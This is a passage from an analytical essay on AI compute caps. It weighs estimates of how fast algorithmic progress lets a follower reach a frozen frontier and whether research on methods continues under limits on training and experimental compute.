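The left-hand side stretches both ends of the scale, where scores move slowly. The last three terms adjust for when a model came out, who built it and anything else specific to it. The period term rises by 0.69 from the first period (up to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024). Tenfold more compute adds 0.79, so better methods shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

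Almost all of the gain appears between the first period and the middle one, and the estimate for the last period is no higher than for the middle one, so the trend is less steady than that yearly figure suggests. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain over the whole span is about 2.2-fold, too small to distinguish statistically from no gain.

The results are very different for the models in the same dataset that used the least compute. Google's Flan-UL2, the first model from a major developer to pass 15% on the corrected scale, took about 10²³·¹ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold fall. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. At least one model had passed 15% by January 2023, 26 months before the end of the sample. If the falls took those 26 months, the compute needed fell about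 6-fold a year among major developers and about 60-fold a year with small developers included.

The dataset's three figures differ because 7.5, the shared gain, describes the whole field, while 50 and 8,000 compare the first model to reach a certain score with the later one that needed the least compute. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even among models from the same developer, released around the same time, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. With that much variation, a search through hundreds of models will find some that appear extremely efficient, because their developers were skilful or tuned them for this sort of test, or because the compute figures are wrong.

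Under a cap, the models that used the least compute are a better guide to when the first follower will reach the frozen frontier, and the shared gain is a better guide to when many others will. According to Mertens and colleagues, shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall, so a follower without those advantages can't count on the full reduction. Also, 15% is a low score compared with GPT-4.5's 84.6%, so we can't assume that the compute needed for the best models will fall as quickly.

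### Differences between laboratories

These regressions have a problem that a larger sample alone wouldn't fix. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, which leaves out differences between laboratories. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias estimates of progress in either direction, because laboratories know something about how good their methods are before they decide how much data to train on. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data and underestimates progress. But a laboratory with good methods might use less data because it can already beat its rivals, and the regression would then attribute too little to data and overestimate progress.

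There is some evidence for the second error. Experimenters who vary the data and keep the methods fixed find that β, the exponent on data in the 2024 equation, is about 0.37, whereas the regression gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the rate by nine. Because the rate is an exponent, this turns a threefold improvement each year into one of 13%. The follower in the earlier example would then need nearly 13 years to catch up instead of 3.6.

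Whitfill treats the factor of nine as tentative, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his co-authors had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. These figures also depend on assumptions. Still, in a review for Epoch AI, a researcher who also worked on the 2024 paper calls the objection potentially devastating.

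The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly answers Whitfill's argument, because it has a separate term for each major developer. If methods had improved by only 13% a year, the shared gain over their sample should have been about 1.2-fold, but they found 7.5-fold. However, the large differences between models from the same company could produce a similar bias, and because the result for major developers is weak, we shouldn't rely too heavily on this answer.

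The fast rates are also doubtful because they imply enormous cumulative gains. At tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI remarks that the two models don't look different enough for that. The review attributes much of the gain to better training data and some of it to methods that help more at larger scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), such methods may account for most of the measured progress up to 2023.

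The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, is more sceptical. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks the steady exponential in the 2024 paper is mostly an artefact of the method. He or she estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), have brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

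But an example in the essay also suggests a faster total fall. Nanochat, a recent project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay roughly breaks this 600-fold fall into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, nearly halving every year for seven years. Even if the sceptics are right about the learning methods, savings from better data help a follower just as much, provided it can get the data.

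### When the cost moves from training to use

Reasoning models make these measurements harder to interpret. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which can raise their scores without more training compute but makes each use cost more. In Scher's comparison, Qwen2.5-72B produced 8.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete the index's tests, at a cost of about $3.40. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer reasoning model, took an eleventh of the compute to train but produced about 60 million tokens on the tests, which Scher estimates cost $38, about eleven times as much.

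Shah thought this undermined the comparison, because catch-up progress is meant to measure how quickly a given benefit gets cheaper, and training compute is a poor measure of cost when much of the spending comes after training. Scher replied that running a model usually costs little compared with the budget of anyone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which AI systems produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Shah agreed that such costs wouldn't matter for a catastrophically dangerous task, but he thought current models were far from being able to do one, and that costs do matter for economically useful work. How much running costs matter for a cap therefore depends on the danger. They are a smaller obstacle to a group that wants to make one weapon than to a company that wants to replace thousands of workers, which has to pay for the model's reasoning on every task.

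Studies differ in how they treat reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because their data didn't cover compute spent on answering. Scher included such models at their highest effort, which counts their higher scores but not the compute spent on answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, but there is too little public data on post-training to establish a trend.

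The cost of running models gives a partial check on the estimates for training. For open-weight models with a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, better methods cut the price 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. That figure excludes savings from cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a given capability have fallen 9- to 900-fold a year. Scher took the evidence on running costs as a small reason to lower his estimate for training.

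### How soon a follower would reach the frozen frontier

Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is the author's personal judgement, and he expects it to change. He thinks the true rate is at least several-fold, mainly because different methods all support this. Individual cases also support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That improvement corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold reduction in compute a year.

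The table applies the main estimates to the earlier example of a follower with a flat budget and 132 times less compute than the leader.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 3.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared gain | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | no yearly interval | 3.2 |
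| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | earlier estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.9 |
| Scher, overall view | models of 2023–2025 and earlier estimates | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |

Epoch AI's interval implies that the follower would need between 1.2 and 5.1 years. Disagreements about the fastest rates of improvement hardly matter, because going from 20-fold to 60-fold a year would save the follower less than five months. Disagreements about the slowest rates matter much more, because the follower would need more than nine years if methods improved by only 30% a year.

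The faster estimates may also be too high if the frontier stopped advancing, because researchers measured them while followers could still learn from new, stronger models.

Once the follower passes the frozen frontier, it has nobody ahead to copy. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, better methods would raise its capability by about 0.30 points a year, and getting 30% more computation per dollar each year would add another 0.04. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above the original GPT-4. At that pace, the follower would need about three years to get as far past the frontier as GPT-5 was past GPT-4, or two to seven years given the uncertainty about how fast methods improve.

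## Whether the gains reach developers with small budgets

The formula for overtaking a frozen leader assumes that better methods help every developer equally. But some methods save a lot of compute in a very large training run and little or none in a small one. If most progress has come from such methods, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, measured on ever larger models, overstates what developers with small budgets have gained.

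### Gains that grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. If the old training run uses C operations and the gain at that size is f(C), the new method needs C / f(C) operations to produce an equally good model.

Suppose that for one improvement f(C) = 2 at every scale. A student can replace a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP with one of 5 × 10¹⁴, and a company can replace a run of 10²² with one of 5 × 10²¹, so both halve their compute. A second improvement is scale-dependent, with f(C) equal to 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and rising 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The student now needs a sixth of the original compute. At 10²² FLOP the gain is about 3,700, so the company can match its original run with less than 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Someone who tested the second improvement only on small models would not see how much it helps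 large ones.

### What small experiments found

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023. The paper appeared in November 2025, and a revision a year later changed several of its main numbers. The figures here are from the revision unless otherwise noted.

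Gundlach's team took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. No single component mattered much. Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output) by 1.17. Together, the changes they tested this way account for less than a tenfold gain.

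The gains from separate components also don't multiply. When the team reverted four components at once, multiplying the separate results gave an expected 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, the expected gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The paper's analogy is putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

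An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. The team trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. With ten times the compute, the part of the error that training can remove fell by 19% for the modern Transformer and by 14% for the LSTM. At these rates, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer rebuilt with components from 2017 improved almost as steeply as the modern one, so later refinements seem to have saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

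The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that this approach produced models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. By the formula in Gundlach's paper, correcting this mistake gives very little gain at 10²⁰ FLOP but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the compute budget of 2023.

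At that budget, the team extrapolates a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. Multiplying this by the 3.7-fold correction and a factor of 2.6 for everything else they counted gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which the team uses because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

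| Compute | Gain, first version (2025) | Gain, revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP, tested changes only | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | | about 20× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | |
| Largest scale considered | about 21,400× | 3,360× |

The first version seemed to account for nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain. The revision falls short by a factor of 6.5, which the team thinks could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the slopes or many small improvements they didn't count. Varying the difference between the slopes by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more robust than any of the totals, because those two changes accounted for most of the gain in all these variations.

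### Progress when compute stands still

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how one invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and after that change only the size of their models. Measured against the LSTM, their methods improve tenfold between 2018 and 2025, although nobody invents anything new in that time.

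The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the comparison. In Gundlach's paper, a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network is used for each word) gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so its rate of progress is zero. If a follower and a frozen leader both use Transformers, the second comparison applies, and the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs does not narrow the gap between them.

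*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, applies this to limits on compute. Using the first version's figures, it reports a 21,400-fold gain when compute grows as it did historically and a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these into efficiency doubling times of 7 and 13 months. The revised totals support a similar slowdown, since interpolating between them gives a gain of roughly 100-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little over half of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale.

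Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than one would expect if the compute required fell threefold each year. It gives the example of a draft international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and cites the threefold rate as a reason to ban research on methods as well. At that rate, a run at the limit would after ten years match one that needs 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match one that needs about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth as much. That is still slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so even at the slower rate, a run within the limit could match the 2025 frontier in a decade.

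But in the comparison between 21,400 and 155, compute not only stops growing but is also fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a billionth of Aguirre's proposed ceiling. If developers had been able to use 2023 levels of compute from 2012 onwards, switching to the Transformer would have brought its full large-scale gain immediately, and the total gain by 2023 would have been the same 3,360-fold as with growing compute. Most of it would have come in two jumps, in 2017 and 2022.

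So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Forethought's. Until somebody finds another method as important as the Transformer, a cap should hold much better than the threefold rate implies. Such a discovery could make the cap much less effective almost at once, especially if the frontier were frozen at a higher level, because scale-dependent methods save the most at large scale. Forethought recognises part of this difficulty. It thinks the new picture could raise or lower estimates of future progress at constant compute, since undiscovered methods need not resemble the old ones.

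If compute keeps growing, by contrast, scale-dependent methods may make progress in methods harder to slow. Forethought discusses the AI 2040 proposal, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on methods. It doubts this would work, because good scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and any researcher who tried it would notice. Larger runs would also make new methods worthwhile.

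A cap on every developer keeps those who obey it at scales where the leaders have already worked. If a government instead halts only a few named laboratories, other companies can keep buying chips and reach scales that nobody has explored, where such methods would be easiest to find.

### Improvements that work on small models

Some improvements don't need a large budget. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They tested examples of both on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small public reimplementation of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

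They conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress without stopping it. But one of the team, Josephson, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. This rough figure agrees with Gundlach's paper, although the two teams disagree about individual methods. For example, the newer encoding of word order gave a 1.7-fold gain in the Chicago experiments and a 1.44-fold gain in Gundlach's. Also, FlashAttention, one of the three methods in the 3.5-fold gain, saves time rather than operations, so it helps a developer who rents chips by the hour but would not help one with a fixed allowance of FLOP.

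We also can't tell from a 3.5-fold gain how often such methods turn up. For that we need an experiment that follows small models over several years, like the one Patel and Han (2026) ran in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models with combinations of the two, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

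At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold you would get by multiplying the two separate gains. All of this progress came after the Transformer and used public materials, so a university group could have achieved the whole gain. I put more weight on this figure than on any other as an estimate of what small developers can expect, though the tests were easy and the choice of recipes affects the result.

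It is unclear how far the data gains would carry over to larger models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training data carefully, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter data at all. But a comparison of datasets cited in Gundlach's paper, run at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, still claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Data gains therefore seem to last at least some way beyond the scale Patel and Han tested.

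Patel and Han studied selections from public web text, mostly from the same archive, and they warn that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock. Leading companies also buy data. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including the tasks on which models practise, and that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. A developer with a small budget gets the improvements from this data only if somebody publishes the data or if the developer can extract the improvements from a finished model.

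### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of strong results from limited compute is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a restricted version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, that run cost about $5.6 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, about eleven times as many, and according to Sanderson and colleagues, Llama's performance was similar or worse.

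The elevenfold difference is a poor estimate of what any particular method contributed, because the chips, the data and many details of training also differed. The number of operations in an hour of chip time varies too. Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Llama was an easy model to beat if Shah was right that its methods were inefficient. The $5.6 million covers only the last run, not the experiments before it.

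DeepSeek-V3 is still good evidence that a company with limited access to the best chips can come close to the frontier, but it isn't evidence that a developer with a small budget can. Using 2.788 million chip-hours in two months takes about 1,900 chips, far more than most university groups have. Josephson also points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. One was mixture of experts, which needs large-scale hardware to hold and connect all the parts of the network, even though only some of them process any given word.

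The gain from mixture of experts may depend more on scale than Gundlach's paper allows. The paper puts it at no more than twofold at any scale, based on other people's experiments. Forethought cites two much higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. The two estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right that it grows with compute, less of past progress was available to small developers than the paper's 88% figure suggests, and companies of DeepSeek's size had most of the benefit.

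### Extrapolation and reinforcement learning

All of this depends heavily on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that the first version of Gundlach's paper used LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at 10²³. The revision stops at 1.3 × 10²², which is still an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. A slope measured on tiny models might flatten or steepen over that range. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and Gundlach's team concedes that better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. If so, the Transformer's advantage would depend less on scale than it appears to.

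Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this, because their extra gains come from larger training runs. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause, but allows that better data could be worth more at larger scale. The improvement without much more compute is the main reason to doubt that a compute cap would make progress very slow, though it happened at a scale far beyond what a small developer can afford.

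Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Neither Gundlach nor Sanderson tested it. It may favour large models, because training has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes the technique's recent success partly to base models becoming good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

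Nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and one would be difficult to design. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each of which affects the outcome. Its greatest value is probably that models get better at tasks unlike those they practised on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Forethought would be surprised if the technique didn't depend somewhat on scale, but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. Even if Forethought is right, a small developer can avoid paying for that scale by starting from a strong open-weight model that already earns some reward.

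### A university group and a large company

Suppose a university group trains its own models from scratch with 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount that $1,000 buys in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, and better chips give it 30% more computation per dollar each year. If methods also improved threefold a year at every scale, then after ten years its runs would be worth about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at today's efficiency, more than was used to train GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023. If gains depend on scale and the group gets only the 1.57-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured on small models, its runs would be worth about 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

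The follower from the earlier example, with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is already far above the scale at which the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction help, and it can use mixture of experts as DeepSeek did. It doesn't have to discover any of these methods itself. However, a frozen leader that used the same methods keeps its 132-fold advantage in compute, so the follower needs improvements that the leader didn't have on the day of the freeze. If these bring a 1.57-fold gain each year, the follower catches up after 6.8 years instead of 3.6. The slower rate comes from much smaller models and leaves out reinforcement learning, so the wait could easily be shorter.

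A new method that cut the compute needed at the frontier's scale 352-fold, as Gundlach estimates the Transformer did at the scale of 2023, would be more than enough for the company to overtake the frozen leader with its existing chips. The university group starts five million times behind, so the same discovery would still leave it needing about 14,000 times more compute than it has.

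## Whether research on better methods continues when compute is capped

Somebody has to discover the better methods that would let a follower overtake a frozen leader. Researchers mostly do this by changing one thing, training a model and checking whether it got better. That takes experimental compute, which is used to test ideas rather than to train the final model. A cap on compute might therefore also slow the research that would otherwise weaken the cap. How much it slows that research depends on how much compute finding a useful idea takes.

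### What 36 innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Both are open-weight models whose developers, Meta and DeepSeek, described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips used. Speed is given in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s), and an H100 runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

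| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Speed of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO (2019) | spreads a model's memory over many chips | negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | speeds up one step of the Transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | balance model size against data | 10²³ FLOP | unknown |
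| Multi-token prediction (2024) | trains a model to predict several words ahead | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | unknown |

The team that invented the Transformer trained all its models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. These are mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them in a few training steps.

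Barnett concludes that even a very strict cap would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether it was set at the compute used to train GPT-2 or at eight H100s. The two limits would have blocked different work, though. His table gives the hardware for 23 innovations, of which nine needed more than eight H100s. Seven of those nine are techniques for spreading training over many machines, which are of little use to anyone restricted to eight chips. The GPT-2 limit, which caps total operations, would instead have blocked compute-intensive tests of new network designs and training goals, such as multi-token prediction.

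The hardware is unknown for the other 13, and ten of these took more than 10²² FLOP, so a limit of eight chips might have blocked more than half. But researchers can make up for slow hardware by running it for longer. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, and only seven of the 36 innovations took more than that.

For innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations needed to develop one grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware needed grew 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than the amount of computation a dollar buys, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher and exempts trial models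 that researchers discard.

The growth is also in the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with plenty of chips have little reason to run small experiments or to stop unpromising ones early. If chips became scarce, they would presumably do both, and they might turn to ideas that take little compute to test and help small models most.

### Failed experiments, large-scale tests and closed laboratories

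Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers. Researchers also try many things that don't work, and he has no figures for those. In his table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP. Even if failed attempts meant that every success took ten times the published amount, 14 would still fit under that limit, since nine of them took almost no compute to begin with.

The omission of large-scale testing is more serious. An idea may work on a small model and fail on a big one, and the paper that introduces it often doesn't include the expensive test. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. It adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Under a strict cap, researchers might have thought of reasoning training without ever learning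 that it works.

Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. The two that mattered most in Gundlach's analysis were the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A GPT-2-sized cap would have allowed the Transformer, the more important of the two, which took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but blocked the Chinchilla correction, which took more than 2,000 times as much. The Chinchilla correction hardly matters for models small enough to comply with such a cap, so some of the compute-intensive research that a cap prevents would have been useful only above the cap.

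The catalogue omits post-training, the source of much recent progress, and any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keep secret, which they may have developed at much larger scale. Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may have needed less compute because post-training itself used less, but he doesn't expect this to last as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. His results are therefore good evidence that pre-training research would continue under most proposed caps, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

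### A race on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, comes close to testing what people can do with fixed hardware. Volunteers try to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Anyone can submit a faster program, which others can then build on.

The NanoGPT speedrun started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the records for 2025. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system, also called Aster, that set a new record in February 2026. The June record comes from a social media post listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which is a weaker source. The dates of the first and third records are approximate.

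| Date | Record | Speedup since the previous row | Equivalent speedup per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes | | |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× | 15× or more |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds | 1.5× | 3.2× |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 1.2× | 1.9× |

The gains are much smaller than in the first year, but they have continued. Since January 2025 the program has become 2.3 times as fast, or about 1.8-fold a year, even though the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and observers thought the competition had reached its limit. That rate is close to the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured on small models.

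A fast start is typical when nobody has yet tried hard to optimise a program. In a similar competition for models that analyse tables of data, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026), in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, report that training time on a single chip fell from 74 minutes to less than one. Some of this early progress comes from using chips better, which has a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a chip can't be more than 100% busy, and that one speedrun record improved by 9% when somebody installed a newer version of the underlying software. But most of the NanoGPT gains seem to come from needing fewer operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI systems to estimate the operations behind each record and found that they fell roughly in line with training time.

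The discoveries have also been useful outside the competition. The developers of Kimi K2, one of the largest open-weight models, trained it with Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights that came out of the speedrun. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), took many of the improvements in his cheap replica of GPT-2 from the speedrun.

The speedrun is an imperfect test of a cap for two reasons. The eight-chip rule applies only to the run that counts, so contributors may use any number of chips to look for ideas. They can also borrow methods from laboratories that work at far larger scale. The record program uses rotary position encoding and 8-bit arithmetic, both of which appear in Barnett's catalogue. Experiments for the catalogue's paper on 8-bit training used 10²³ FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much as one record run. If a cap stopped the larger laboratories from experimenting,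 small projects would have fewer methods to borrow.

### A model in which experiments drive progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a much less optimistic view of research without growing compute. They borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of methods, so A doubles when a given capability needs half the training compute. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more compute. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed of research. If λ is lower, some of the extra experiments duplicate one another. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant E raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same amount every year,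 which is a shrinking percentage of A.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and experimental compute have grown together, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of capability, as measured by METR's task lengths. OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, had compute growing more slowly after 2028. Under those plans, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2033, four years later than if the trend continued unchanged.

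One check of part of the model compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Task length rose with training compute in nearly the same way in both families, as the model predicts. But this tests how compute affects capability, not whether better methods come from experiments. Compute and staff grew quickly in the same years that methods improved quickly, so it is hard to tell from the record which change caused which.

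The equation also tells us what happens if a cap stops experimental compute from growing. Let A₀ be the efficiency on the day of the freeze and g₀ its growth rate on that day. With E constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β). This means that A^β rises by the same amount each year, namely βg₀ × A₀^β. After t years,

A/A₀ = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

We can set g₀ to ln 3.5, since Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. The table applies the formula to the follower that starts with 1/132 of the leader's compute. It is illustrative because nobody has measured β directly. In the last column, we assume that chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year for both experiments and final training, and that λ is 0.95 times β.

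| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Gain from methods in five years, compute fixed | Years to close the gap, compute fixed | Years to close the gap, budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 0) | 525× | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 17× | 17 | 5.3 |
| β = 1 | 7× | 105 | 6.7 |

If nobody's compute grows, the wait could be from four years to a century. If budgets are flat but chips keep getting cheaper, it could be three to seven years. In this model, a cap adds decades to the wait only if it limits both experiments and training runs to a fixed number of operations.

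Few proposals would hold experimental compute constant. Aguirre's ceiling applies to each model, so companies could keep buying chips and use them all for experiments. A halt at named laboratories would end their experiments at once. If the field's experimental compute fell tenfold, research would be nine times slower with λ at 0.95 and three times slower with λ at 0.475. But followers would lose only the results they would have learned about, and the leading companies already keep many of their results secret. After the initial drop, the remaining developers' experimental compute could grow again. To keep it constant, a government would need something like Barnett's scheme, which gives each developer a fixed monthly allowance of operations and enforces it through cloud providers or counters built into the chips.

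### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β but not β itself. Whitfill and colleagues take a value of about 0.95 for OpenAI from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) arrives at 1 by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research inputs, both of which it puts at threefold a year. Epoch AI describes the published estimates as very uncertain, with values on both sides of 1.

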